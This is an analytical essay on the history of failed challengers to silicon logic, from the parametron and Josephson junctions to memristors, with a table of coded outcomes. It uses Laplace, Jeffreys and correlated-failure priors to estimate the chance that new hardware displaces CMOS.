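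By the time of Fujitsu's memory, however, IBM had a 5-kilobit silicon cache chip that responded in under a nanosecond at room temperature. Mody reports that the Japanese programme, like IBM's, concluded that silicon had improved too fast to catch up with. Different managers with better materials got the same result, which makes bad management a less likely explanation for IBM's failure. The Japanese work counts as part of the same attempt as IBM's.

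**Rapid single flux quantum (RSFQ) logic** avoids punch-through because its junctions emit a short pulse and then reset themselves. NSA's *Superconducting Technology Assessment* (2005) called it an excellent candidate for a petaflops supercomputer (a million billion calculations a second). The expert panel found "no significant outstanding research issues" and said design of the machine could begin by 2010 if the government spent between $372 million and $437 million over five years. The best working hardware in the report included a processor with 6,300 junctions, seven instructions and a 16 GHz clock.

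The assessment argued that CMOS had reached the limits of its scalability. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner, a supercomputer made from conventional silicon chips, passed a petaflop, two years before design work on the superconducting supercomputer could have started.

Three of the assessment's signatories, Fernand Bedard, Nancy Welker and John Pinkston, had followed IBM's Josephson work on the NSA's behalf since the early 1970s. They knew the technology extremely well, but Kahneman and Tversky's warning about close involvement with a case applies to them. The panel acknowledged that memory was still a problem and attributed this mostly to a lack of research.

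The US intelligence research agency IARPA later started another programme to develop the parts of a superconducting supercomputer, as Electronics Cooling's *NSA finally has a plan for their superconducting supercomputer* (2016) reported. CCAS's *Commercial Applications* still describes making small loops with enough inductance as a challenge, the same difficulty that had limited IBM's cache.

RSFQ is coded as "niche survival" because the American company Hypres had run a commercial foundry for superconducting chips since 1983. Much of the demand came from governments. According to Tech Monitor, Hypres and two other US firms that became able to make Josephson devices after IBM withdrew seemed to concentrate on military work. A coder who considers the foundry too small to count would enter "open", since government programmes were still running in 2020.

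### Parametrons and fast semiconductors

**The parametron** came closest to success. Eiichi Goto of the University of Tokyo invented it in 1954. It is a circuit that settles into one of two opposite phases of oscillation when driven at twice its natural frequency. The two phases represent 0 and 1. Japan's first parametron computer, the MUSASINO-1, was completed in March 1957. It used about 5,400 parametrons and cost 15 million yen to prototype, according to the IT History Society. Its designers copied the architecture of the American ILLIAC I so that it could run the ILLIAC's large library of programs.

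Japanese companies sold parametron computers for a few years, but transistors were faster. The Electrotechnical Laboratory had a transistor computer working by 1956 and a successor in 1957. Yamada, of Tokyo Denki University, writes that manufacturers based commercial machines on the successor's design. The parametron disappeared from new computers in the 1960s.

The parametron's grade is abandonment, though one could reasonably argue for partial displacement. Japan had so few computers in the late 1950s that parametron machines may have made up more than a tenth of new capacity there. But Japan was a small part of the world market, and the parametron at first competed with vacuum tubes rather than silicon.

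Fowler gives a checklist that helps explain several of the other failures. A logic device must amplify, because each gate drives several others. It must restore its output to a fixed level and keep its input isolated from its output. It must also charge the wires quickly, because charging them usually limits a chip's speed more than the switch itself does.

**Tunnel diodes** switch very fast, but they have only two terminals, which must serve as both input and output. This makes it difficult to isolate inputs from outputs in a large circuit. They count as a niche survival because small quantities are still used in microwave equipment. Whether they belong in the record is debatable, since the evidence that backers meant them to take over computing comes mainly from later lists of failed logic schemes.

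**Gunn-effect logic** also failed in computing. Fowler doesn't give the reason, so the cause is listed as "unknown". Gunn devices continued to sell as microwave sources, for example in radar, so the grade is again niche survival.

**Gallium arsenide** had a better chance because it could be made into ordinary transistors. Electrons move through it more easily than through silicon, so a small circuit can be faster. But Fowler argues that silicon's great advantage is its oxide, which forms readily on the surface, insulates well, keeps out impurities and serves as a mask during manufacturing. Gallium arsenide has no comparable oxide and was harder to manufacture consistently, so large circuits were difficult to make.

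IBM's 1983 study similarly concluded that complex, mass-produced gallium arsenide chips would have too small a lead over silicon, if any, to justify the investment, although Mody writes that simple gallium arsenide devices had achieved their theoretical advantages.

Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, used gallium arsenide chips in the Cray-3 anyway. His company installed one Cray-3 at a US research centre in 1993, failed to sell any, and went bankrupt in 1995. Convex, another American manufacturer, did sell some supercomputers with gallium arsenide chips.

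Gallium arsenide amplifiers became common in mobile phones, where silicon chips do the computing. Under the grading rules, this counts as absorption because the material ships inside commercial systems that rely on digital CMOS. Someone who considers radio amplifiers a separate market could call it niche survival.

### Light and analog circuits

**Optical logic** attracted renewed interest in the 1980s, especially at Bell Labs. In January 1990 Alan Huang's group there demonstrated a simple processor that switched light with light. Beams of light normally pass through each other without interacting, so one beam can control another only through some material, and that takes energy. It is also hard to make such a switch small and to give it enough gain to drive the next one. In 1997 Fowler still listed all-optical logic among the most publicised new technologies, but described it as flawed for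 mass use. The grade for optical logic is abandonment. Optical communication thrived, but it carries data between computers and does not replace their logic.

**Analog neural chips** appeared around 1990, when interest in neural networks was high. Intel's ETANN, introduced in 1989, stored 10,240 weights as electric charge and multiplied inputs by them in analog circuits. Today's analog in-memory chips use the same basic idea. Accuracy was a problem. Fowler warned that in analog logic, small errors from noise or differences between devices "tend to propagate disastrously after many stages". Ordinary digital processors were improving quickly and could run any kind of neural network. Intel dropped the product in the 1990s.

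ETANN is the closest match in the record to a modern AI accelerator, so it matters how certain its coding is. The chip was clearly abandoned, but it is less clear that it was aimed at a mainstream class of computing. Intel sold it for specialised tasks such as pattern recognition, which were not mainstream at the time, so a strict coder would leave it out.

### Molecules, nanotubes and memristors

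**Molecular electronics** would use individual molecules as switches and wires. In 1998 the chemist Richard Smalley said the idea had come to nothing in the 1970s mostly because nobody had good molecular wires, which carbon nanotubes now provided. He predicted that the industry would spend tens of billions of dollars on making features smaller than 100 nanometres, and that molecular electronics would be the only option beyond that point. Silicon transistors went well below 100 nanometres within a few years. Mody concluded in 2017 that molecular electronics and related carbon materials had displaced silicon "not at all commercially". The grade is abandonment, though funding was scattered over many laboratories and a strict coder might doubt that anyone built a reliable logic circuit.

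**Carbon nanotubes** got much further as transistors. Researchers at Stanford built a simple nanotube computer in 2013, and a team at MIT built a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors in 2019. Manufacturing was the main obstacle, because a chip needs very pure semiconducting tubes in the right places. Smalley's company merged with Unidym in 2007, and a Korean electronics firm bought the combined business in 2011. Nanotubes are classed as "niche survival" because they are used as a material in other products. If only nanotube logic counts, they should be classed as "open".

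**Memristors** are components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. HP announced one in 2008, and in 2014 it presented The Machine, a computer to be built around a huge pool of memristor memory. The memristors weren't ready for the 2017 prototype, so it used 160 terabytes of conventional DRAM instead. The Machine never became a product line, so the grade is abandonment. This grade could be disputed on two grounds. HP's main use for memristors was storage, which would exclude them from the record, and similar resistive memories ship inside some silicon chips, which would make the outcome absorption.

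**Magnetic bubble memory** stored bits as tiny magnetised regions that moved through a thin film. Texas Instruments and Intel sold it from the late 1970s, but cheaper disks and semiconductor memory took most of its market during the 1980s. It only stored data, so it is not counted.

### The outcome table

The record contains twelve attempts in ten technology families, since the cryotron, Josephson logic and RSFQ are all superconducting. The causes in the table have these meanings:

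- **Rival's progress:** conventional hardware improved enough to remove the advantage.
- **Weak switch:** the device was too slow, didn't reset reliably, or lacked gain, isolation or accuracy.
- **Hard to make:** large, uniform circuits or arrays were too difficult to manufacture.
- **No memory:** the logic worked, but no suitable memory existed.
- **No market:** too few customers wanted the product to pay for its development.

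| Attempt | Approximate dates | Known scale | Outcome | Proximate causes | What could be disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametron | 1954–1960s | ¥15 million for one prototype | Abandonment | Rival's progress | Perhaps partial displacement in Japan; began before silicon was the incumbent |
| Cryotron | 1955–1965 | About 100 people at IBM | Abandonment | Rival's progress; weak switch; hard to make | Which cause mattered most |
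| Tunnel-diode logic | Late 1950s–1960s | Unknown | Niche survival | Weak switch | Whether backers proposed it for mainstream computing |
| Josephson logic | 1964–about 1990 | 125 people and $20 million a year at IBM | Abandonment | Rival's progress; weak switch; no memory | Which cause mattered most |
| Gunn-effect logic | 1960s–1970s | Unknown | Niche survival | Unknown | Whether its funding was large enough |
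| Gallium arsenide logic | 1970s–1995 | Unknown | Absorption | Rival's progress; hard to make; no market | Perhaps niche survival |
| Optical logic | 1980s–1990s | Unknown | Abandonment | Weak switch | Whether later photonic chips continue the same attempt |
| RSFQ | 1980s–2020 | $372–437 million requested in 2005 | Niche survival | Rival's progress; no memory; no market | Perhaps open |
| Analog neural chips | Late 1980s–1990s | Unknown | Abandonment | Rival's progress; weak switch | Whether they aimed at mainstream computing |
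| Molecular electronics | 1970s–2000s | Unknown | Abandonment | Hard to make | Whether it had a working circuit; could merge with nanotubes |
| Carbon nanotube logic | 1990s–2020 | Unknown | Niche survival | Hard to make | Perhaps open |
| Memristors and The Machine | 2008–2017 | Unknown | Abandonment | Hard to make | Whether it was only memory; perhaps absorption |

Seven attempts ended in abandonment, four in niche survival and one in absorption. The parametron is the only one that might count as a partial displacement, and its outcome is disputed. If RSFQ and nanotubes are counted as still open, ten closed cases remain. The funding data are weak because peak staff numbers are available only for the cryotron and Josephson logic. Most of the other attempts are included because their funding is unknown, and they may not have passed the threshold of twelve people.

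| Cause | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Rival's progress | 6 |
| Weak switch | 5 |
| Hard to make | 5 |
| No memory | 2 |
| No market | 2 |
| Unknown | 1 |

The total exceeds twelve because five attempts have more than one cause. The most common cause needs some caution because conventional hardware was improving throughout the period, which makes it an easy explanation for any failure. This cause is best supported where decision-makers or participants in the work cited it, as with General Electric's cryotrons and IBM's Josephson logic. The evidence is weaker for analog neural chips.

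Silicon's progress also made other problems harder to survive, because silicon kept improving while a challenger worked on its manufacturing or memory. *Alternatives to Silicon*, a chapter by a Cambridge engineer responding to the industry's 2005 roadmap, argued that the longer CMOS continued, the harder it would be for any alternative to replace it. It correctly predicted that the next two generations of silicon chips would arrive on schedule. The NSA's panel, writing at about the same time, knew much more about superconducting circuits but misjudged how much further silicon could improve.

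## Turning a record of no successes into a probability

None of the twelve attempts in the record displaced silicon, but that doesn't show that the next challenger has no chance. Challengers with modest prospects would often produce the same record. If each had a 5% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, all twelve would fail 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). With a 10% chance each, they would all fail 28% of the time.

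Medical statisticians face this problem often, because a small trial may end without a single case of the side effect being studied. Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). Quigley and Revie later objected that the usual estimate, successes divided by trials, is inadequate for cautious decision-makers because it assigns zero probability to anything that hasn't happened yet. Even a long record leaves some doubt, since an event with a true probability of 0.5% has about a 0.7% chance of never appearing in 1,000 trials, according to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026).

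### Three estimates

The examples below start with 15 failures, a count that slightly looser inclusion rules might produce, and then use the actual 12.

**Laplace's rule of succession** comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated the unknown chance of success, p, as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each failure shifts belief towards small values of p. The average value of p after n failures is:

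∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, fifteen failures and no successes give the next challenger a 1/17 (5.9%) chance of success, and twelve failures give 1/14 (7.1%). The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the fraction of successes. Zabell (1989) traces the long dispute over it. Augustus De Morgan, who supported the rule, cautioned in 1847 that it describes someone who knows only the run of outcomes, and that real people usually know more.

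**The Jeffreys prior** puts more weight on values of p close to 0 or 1, so it suits things that tend to work either nearly always or hardly ever. It is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure, which makes the estimate after n failures 0.5/(n + 1). That is 0.5/16, or 3.1%, for fifteen cases and 0.5/13, or 3.8%, for twelve. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends this prior as one of two good ways to calculate an interval for samples of 40 or fewer. Its tests concern the interval, so they don't prove that the 3.8% estimate is the best forecast.

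**The exact upper bound** needs no prior. It is the largest value of p at which a run of n failures would still have a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 18% for fifteen cases and 22% for twelve. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small drug trials. In its example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%, but not that the treatment is safe.

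Many people use 3/n as a shortcut for the 95% bound. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives it from the approximation log(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds only when p is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* reserves the shortcut for samples above 30. For twelve cases the shortcut gives 25%, which is not small, so the exact formula is better.

### The problem with starting at 50%

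Before any evidence, Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both give a challenger a 50% chance of success. In 1960, a forecaster using Laplace's rule would have estimated a 91% chance that at least one of the next ten challengers would displace silicon. The Jeffreys prior would have given 82%. Both figures are implausibly high, given how often ambitious research projects fail.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the most detailed published use of these priors in technology forecasting, ran into the same difficulty. It forecasts when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Researchers had pursued that goal from 1956 to 2020 without success, so Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of reaching it by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given a 91% chance of success in the field's first ten years.

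Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", based on rough comparisons with other ambitious technologies. He favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for one year of research. His central estimate for 2036 was about 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. The first-trial probability affected the answer more than any other input. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI already was to the goal, so his figure was only a starting point.

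The same method works for challengers. If a forecaster starts at 1 in N and gives that opinion the weight of v imaginary successes, the estimate after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Someone who gave each challenger a 1 in 20 chance in 1960, with v = 1, would now give 1/32, or 3.1%, after twelve failures. Someone who started at 1 in 100 would have moved only to 0.9%, because a sceptic would have expected those failures.

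A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, called the framework useless because technology development has no clear first trial. This objection is fair when each calendar year counts as a trial, but weaker when the trials are attempts with recorded start and end dates. Even then, the forecaster has to choose the starting probability by judgement.

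Some sceptics suspect that no challenger will ever succeed. Laplace's rule can't express this view. However long the run of failures, it treats eventual success as certain if enough challengers try. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested a remedy in 1932, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, correct and extend. Haldane gave "never" its own share of the prior, w, and spread the rest evenly as Laplace had. The chance that the next challenger succeeds is then:

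(1 − w) / ((n + 2)(nw + 1))

If w is one half, twelve failures reduce the chance to 1/196, or 0.5%. If w is a tenth, the weight Davidson gave in his central case to his AI milestone being impossible, the chance is 2.9%. One half seems too high for computing hardware, since relays and vacuum tubes were each the standard switch until they were replaced.

### Failures with a common cause

All these calculations treat each failure as separate evidence, but the challengers were all competing with digital CMOS. Its progress is a listed cause of failure for six of the twelve attempts. If any challenger would have failed while silicon was improving so quickly, the record contains one important fact, silicon's long run of progress, repeated several times. It would then be weak evidence about a challenger that arrives when the progress slows.

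Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, whose answers tend to be alike. Their solution is to replace the number of interviews with an effective sample size, which NCHS, the US government's health statistics agency, defines as the sample size divided by the "design effect". If every pair of cases has the same correlation ρ, the formula is:

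effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0 means that one case's failure gives no information about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that all the cases succeed or fail together. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, a software manual, describes replacing the raw count with the effective size in the exact and Jeffreys intervals. NCHS's *Health, United States* uses the exact version, which works well for proportions near zero.

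With a correlation of 0.2, fifteen cases provide as much information as 15/3.8, or about four, independent cases. The Jeffreys estimate rises from 3.1% to about 10%, and the upper bound from 18% to 53%. The actual twelve cases are equivalent to 3.75 independent ones, which gives an estimate of 10.5% and an upper bound of 55%. Collecting more failures of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed five at this correlation.

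The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. A statistician would normally estimate it by checking whether successes and failures cluster, but a record with no successes has no such pattern to measure.

The estimate rises to 10% because discounting the failures gives the evidence less weight, so it moves back towards the prior's implausible 50%. The rise is not evidence in the challengers' favour. For the forecaster who started at 1 in 20, the same adjustment raises the estimate only from 3.1% to 4.2%.

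The plain Jeffreys estimate of 3.8% is therefore more reasonable than the assumptions behind it. Its starting probability is too high, but it also gives too much weight to related failures, and these errors roughly cancel. About 4% is a defensible base rate for a single challenger to displace silicon, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%.

### From one challenger to ten

Governments care less about any particular photonic chip than about whether something, somewhere, will displace digital CMOS. To find the chance that at least one of ten new challengers succeeds, work out the chance that all ten fail and subtract it from one. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, do this one attempt at a time, adding each new failure to the record before estimating the next. After fifteen failures, the chance that ten more follow is:

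- with Laplace's uniform prior, 16/17 × 17/18 × … × 25/26 = 16/26, or 62%
- with the Jeffreys prior, 15.5/16 × 16.5/17 × … × 24.5/25, or 78%

The chance of at least one success is therefore 38% with the uniform prior and 22% with the Jeffreys prior. If we start from the actual twelve failures, the chances are 43% and 26%, respectively.

The chance that at least one of the ten challengers succeeds is 22%. Treating them as independent, each with a 3.1% chance, would give 1 − 0.969¹⁰, or 27%. That is too high because nobody knows the true success rate, and any error in the estimate affects all ten at once. If nine have already failed, the rate is probably lower than 3.1%, and the tenth is less likely to succeed than it seemed at the start.

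Besides sharing an unknown success rate, today's challengers compete with the same GPUs for the same customers, and several need the same kinds of converter, so their outcomes are probably correlated. Suppose each of ten challengers has a 10% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If each pair has a correlation of 0.2, that chance falls to about 43% under the beta-binomial model, a standard way of letting a shared success rate vary. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 10%. An investor who backs ten photonic companies is therefore much less protected against all of them failing than the number of companies suggests.

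The field may also contain fewer than ten attempts. If start-ups developing similar optical chips count as one attempt, as the rival Josephson programmes did, the main alternatives for AI make up about five. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 16% with the Jeffreys prior and 28% with the uniform prior.

### Counting years instead of attempts

Another approach is to count years instead of challengers. It estimates the chance that silicon will be displaced in the next ten years from the fact that it hasn't been displaced in about 65.

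Laplace's rule needs care here because time doesn't divide naturally into trials. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 67% chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 52%. Their answers differ because each started with a prior that gave a 50% chance of an earthquake in one trial, and their trials differ in length.

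To remove this arbitrary choice, Sevilla and Erdil divide time into ever smaller slices. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years approaches:

(1 + t/T)⁻¹

For T = 65 and t = 10, the formula gives an 87% chance of no displacement and a 13% chance of displacement. It still includes one imaginary success, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that this makes the chance of displacement too high when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Using half an imaginary success, as the Jeffreys prior does, changes the exponent to −½ and lowers the chance of displacement to about 7%.

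A rate per attempt gives the chance that a particular challenger will ever succeed, while a rate per year gives the chance that any challenger will succeed by a given date. The difference matters because attempts can last a long time. IBM's Josephson programme ran for 19 years, so the 26% chance for a field of ten has no deadline and is of little use for forecasting 2035. Freitas-Groff likewise estimated the risk from superhuman AI separately per invention, over ten years and over fifty, noting that the total risk from an event is generally higher than the risk within a fixed period.

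The two methods agree if attempts continue at the past rate. Twelve attempts in 65 years is slightly fewer than two a decade. If the next decade brings two, the per-attempt method gives a 7% chance of at least one success with the Jeffreys prior and 13% with the uniform prior, the same figures as the per-year method. The much higher figures for a field of ten come entirely from assuming that engineers now make attempts several times as often as before.

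Each method has a weakness that the other avoids. The rate per attempt depends on how many obscure failures the forecaster found. If historians found another 18, the Jeffreys estimate for a single challenger would fall from 3.8% to 1.6%, while the rate per year would stay the same. But counting years assumes that a year of effort today is as likely to produce a success as a year in 1975. Davidson's central estimate was 4% when he counted trials by calendar year, 8% by researcher-year, and 15% by growth in computing power. The last two were higher because he expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly.

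| Displacement by any challenger | Jeffreys (half a success) | Laplace (one success) |
|---|---|---|
| Among five new attempts, no deadline | 16% | 28% |
| Among ten new attempts, no deadline | 26% | 43% |
| By the end of 2030, counting years since 1960 | 3% | 6% |
| By the end of 2035, counting years since 1960 | 6% | 12% |
| In the next ten years, counting years since 1960 | 7% | 13% |
| In the next ten years, counting years since 1990 | 12% | 22% |

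The last row counts only the period in which CMOS itself was the incumbent technology. Its figures are higher because a shorter record contains less evidence against displacement. They don't mean that CMOS is easier to displace than earlier silicon.

### How the definition of success changes the result

The estimates so far are for displacement. The estimate for partial displacement depends on whether the parametron's share of the Japanese market counts as a success. If it does, the record has one success in twelve, and the Jeffreys estimate becomes 1.5/13, or 11.5%, three times the estimate for no successes.

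Loosening the definition further, so that any lasting product counts as a success, raises the estimate even more, to 42%. Five of the twelve attempts then qualify, including those that led to gallium arsenide phone amplifiers and Gunn-effect radar sources. A chip company could honestly quote 42% to investors and a sceptic could reply with 4% from the same table of outcomes, because they define success differently.

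Freitas-Groff found a similar spread when applying the Jeffreys prior to past inventions. The estimated chance that a major invention would transform society ranged from 1.25% to 17.8%, depending on which inventions counted as major and which as transformative.

| Assumption | Jeffreys | Laplace | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 failures, no successes | 3.1% | 5.9% | 18% |
| 12 failures, no successes | 3.8% | 7.1% | 22% |
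| 10 failures, leaving out RSFQ and nanotubes as still open | 4.5% | 8.3% | 26% |
| 4 failures, keeping only challengers active against CMOS since 1990 | 10% | 17% | 53% |
| 12 failures with a correlation of 0.1 | 7.4% | 13% | 41% |
| 12 failures with a correlation of 0.2 | 10.5% | 17% | 55% |
| 12 failures with a correlation of 0.5 | 18% | 26% | 80% |
| 12 attempts, with the parametron as a partial displacement | 11.5% | 14% | 34% |
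| 12 attempts, with any lasting product as a success | 42% | 43% | 68% |

Adding or removing a few failures barely changes the estimate, but reclassifying a single case as a success, or changing the assumption about how much the failures had in common, can triple it. A forecaster with limited time should therefore check the parametron's market share before looking for a thirteenth failure.

### Common mistakes

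- **Quoting the upper bound as the forecast.** A bound of 22% means that a higher success rate would make twelve straight failures surprising. It doesn't mean that a challenger has a 22% chance.
- **Using the textbook margin of error.** The usual formula multiplies 1.96 by √(p(1 − p)/n), with the observed rate as p. When that rate is zero, so is the margin, and the forecaster appears to be certain. Brown and colleagues show that the formula is unreliable near zero even for large samples. With a true rate of 0.5% and 592 trials, an interval that should contain the truth 95% of the time does so only 79% of the time.
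- **Attaching a date to a rate per attempt.** A 4% chance that a challenger eventually succeeds is not a 4% chance by 2030, and certainly not 4% a year.
- **Counting families in the past and companies in the present.** Merging old laboratories into one attempt raises the estimated success rate, and treating each new start-up as a separate attempt then applies that rate too many times.
- **Correcting for dependence only once.** If past challengers failed together because silicon kept improving, present ones may do so too. Raising the single-challenger estimate to 10% and then treating ten challengers as independent gives 65%, a figure that owes more to the arithmetic than to anything in the record.

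## When new computing hardware did replace old

Computer makers have switched to new kinds of hardware several times since 1950. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, integrated circuits replaced separately packaged transistors, and CMOS replaced the bipolar chips that IBM's Josephson team couldn't beat. A forecaster who studies only the twelve failures could easily conclude that established hardware is never replaced.

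Six replacements can be coded on the same sheet if the incumbent can be any established hardware. The original rules would exclude two of them, transistors because they had largely replaced vacuum tubes by the 1960 cut-off, and semiconductor memory because it only stored data. Including semiconductor memory as a success means also including magnetic bubble memory as a failure.

The majority dates below are estimates based on when leading manufacturers switched, not on market shares. The supercomputer and GPU rows rely on well-known public facts.

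| Change | First paying market | Advantage at entry | Entered the class it took over | Majority of new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum tubes to transistors | Hearing aids, 1952 | Lower power, at a higher price | Mid-1950s | About 1960 (5 years) |
| Separate transistors to integrated circuits | Aerospace computers, 1962 | Smaller and lighter | 1962 | About 1970 (8 years) |
| Magnetic-core to semiconductor memory | Small, fast memories, 1965 | Speed | 1970 | Mid- to late 1970s (5–8 years) |
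| Bipolar to CMOS in mainframes | Aerospace and watches, from the late 1960s | Almost no standby power, but slower | 1994 | About 1998 (4 years) |
| Vector supercomputers to microprocessor clusters | Personal computers, around 1980 | Lower price | Mid-1990s | Early 2000s (about 10 years) |
| CPUs to GPUs for neural networks | Computer games, 1990s | Up to 70 times as fast | About 2009 | Mid-2010s (about 6 years) |

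Most of the newcomers spent years in another market, then took over the new one within four to ten years of entering it. If that pattern holds, a challenger would have to enter commercial service by about 2031 to supply most new AI inference capacity in 2035, and would have to be in service already to do so by the end of 2030.

### What the newcomers offered at first

In the early 1950s transistors were no smaller than tubes and much more expensive, but they used far less power. According to American Heritage's *1947 Fifty Years Ago*, the lower power use repaid the extra cost of a hearing aid within months. Sonotone's first transistor model, in late 1952, combined one transistor with two tubes, according to PBS's *Hearing Aid*. Radio & Television News' *Transistor Industry* (1956) put 1955 transistor sales at just over three million, compared with about 250 million tubes a year.

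Computer builders wanted transistors mainly for their reliability. A single computer might contain 25,000 tubes, and Time's *Transistor Transition* rated semiconductors 99.9% reliable, compared with 80% to 95% for tubes. Fowler remembers an engineer who went back to tubes in the early 1950s because electrons generally move faster through a vacuum than through a solid. The engineer was right, but transistors later became so small that the shorter distance made up for the lower speed.

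Integrated circuits put several transistors and their wiring on one piece of silicon. *IC at Fifty* dates their first use in computers to aerospace systems in 1962. Separate transistors remained the reasonable choice for radios for many years, according to Mody, and some very fast computers also kept using them. Etiemble (2022), in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*, contrasts the CDC 6600, a 1965 supercomputer with separate transistors, with the 1975 Cray-1, which used integrated circuits. IBM's mainframes switched to integrated circuits with the System/370 in 1970. Boyer's *The 360 Revolution*, an IBM company history, describes the early System/370 machines as five times faster and 70% cheaper, though other improvements to the machines probably contributed.

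Core memory stored each bit in a tiny magnetic ring. *The Intel 1103* (Sideris, 1973) reports that when Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968, they concluded that none of the popular alternatives could quickly catch up with core's falling cost. So they entered the market with small, fast memories while developing a denser chip for mainframes. That chip, the 1103, went on sale for $60 in 1970, and its average price had fallen to $4 by 1973. Engineers hated its complicated timing but used it because it was cheap. Makers of small systems adopted it first, and mainframe shipments began to grow in mid-1972. The six million chips expected to ship in 1973 still held little data compared with core.

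Vector supercomputers used expensive custom processors that applied one instruction to a whole list of numbers. Clusters of microprocessors were harder to program but much cheaper, because buyers of personal computers had already paid to develop the chips. Gamers likewise paid for the development of GPUs, which perform many simple calculations at once and so suit neural networks. In 2009 researchers at Stanford reported GPU speeds up to 70 times those of a CPU for one kind of network. Three years later Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, on two gaming GPUs.

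### How CMOS overtook bipolar logic

In 1963 Chih-Tang Sah and Frank Wanlass of Fairchild showed that CMOS circuits draw almost no power on standby, but the circuits were slow. RCA made CMOS chips for aerospace and then for commercial customers (Computer History Museum, *1963*). Its 1968 commercial logic family could not simply replace the standard bipolar chips, because even the pins were in different places (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, *CMOS general-purpose logic ICs appear*). The first widely recognised consumer product with CMOS was a $2,100 digital watch that Hamilton unveiled in 1970 (Computer History Museum, *Tortoise of Transistors Wins the Race*).

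Bipolar chips gave off more heat per square millimetre as their gates shrank. The fastest bipolar gates steer a steady current along one of two paths, so they use as much power when idle as when switching. In 1979 IBM researchers worked out how such a gate would behave at smaller sizes. Tak Ning, a member of the team, explains that it would switch faster but use the same power, because a silicon junction needs almost the same voltage to turn on whatever its area. If engineers shrink the gates to 0.7 of their former width, about twice as many fit in the same space, so each square millimetre gives off about twice as much heat. After five such steps, it gives off about 32 times as much.

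CMOS followed a different rule until the mid-2000s. In each generation, as Etiemble sets out, engineers reduced the dimensions, voltage and capacitance to about 0.7 of their former values, and the clock could run 1.4 times as fast. The power a gate uses in switching is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it changed by a factor of:

0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.48

Twice as many gates, each using about half the power, produced roughly the same heat per square millimetre. CMOS designers could therefore keep adding gates after bipolar designers had reached the limits of cooling.

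IBM's engineers had this information but didn't expect CMOS to win. Three of them, Rymaszewski, Walsh and Leehan, submitted a survey of IBM's chips, *Semiconductor Logic Technology in IBM*, in December 1980, around the time the company's task force voted to cancel the Josephson programme. They predicted "a bright future for bipolar technology" and mentioned that an era of Josephson junctions might follow. They presented CMOS as an option for watches and hand-held devices. According to Mody, IBM had developed CMOS and discarded it, and the rest of the industry later forced the company to take it up again.

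In the early 1990s, a typical IBM 9121 mainframe cost $1.5 million but was only about twice as fast as a $10,000 personal computer with an Intel 486 processor, according to *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021). The comparison is rough because the mainframe also had much better memory access and input-output.

IBM announced its last bipolar mainframe in 1993 and its first CMOS one in 1994. Slegel and Averill (1999), two of IBM's processor designers, write that the early CMOS machines were good value but slower than the bipolar ones, so IBM kept selling both. IBM also let customers link several CMOS machines. The 1997 CMOS model matched the speed of the last bipolar system, and Nextgov's *IBM rolls out new CMOS products* (1997) reported that IBM had announced "the end of bipolar development activity". The 1998 model was more than twice as fast as the 1997 one,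 and according to Tech Monitor, its processor module used a fifth of the electricity of the bipolar module.

Hitachi instead combined bipolar and CMOS circuits on the same chips, which made its mainframe processors three to four times as fast as single-chip CMOS ones. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS* says that high-end customers overwhelmingly preferred Hitachi's machines for three or four years. It dates IBM's catch-up to 1999 rather than 1997, perhaps because it compares IBM's machines with Hitachi's faster ones. Hitachi then bought CMOS chips from IBM.

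### What a forecaster would have missed in 1980

The parametron, the cryotron, tunnel-diode logic and Gunn-effect logic had all failed by about 1980. Based on these four failures, the Jeffreys estimate would have given each new challenger a 10% chance of success (0.5/5). That figure isn't obviously wrong, since the two leading candidates of the time, Josephson logic and gallium arsenide, both failed. But less than 20 years later, CMOS, which wasn't among these challengers, replaced bipolar logic in mainframes.

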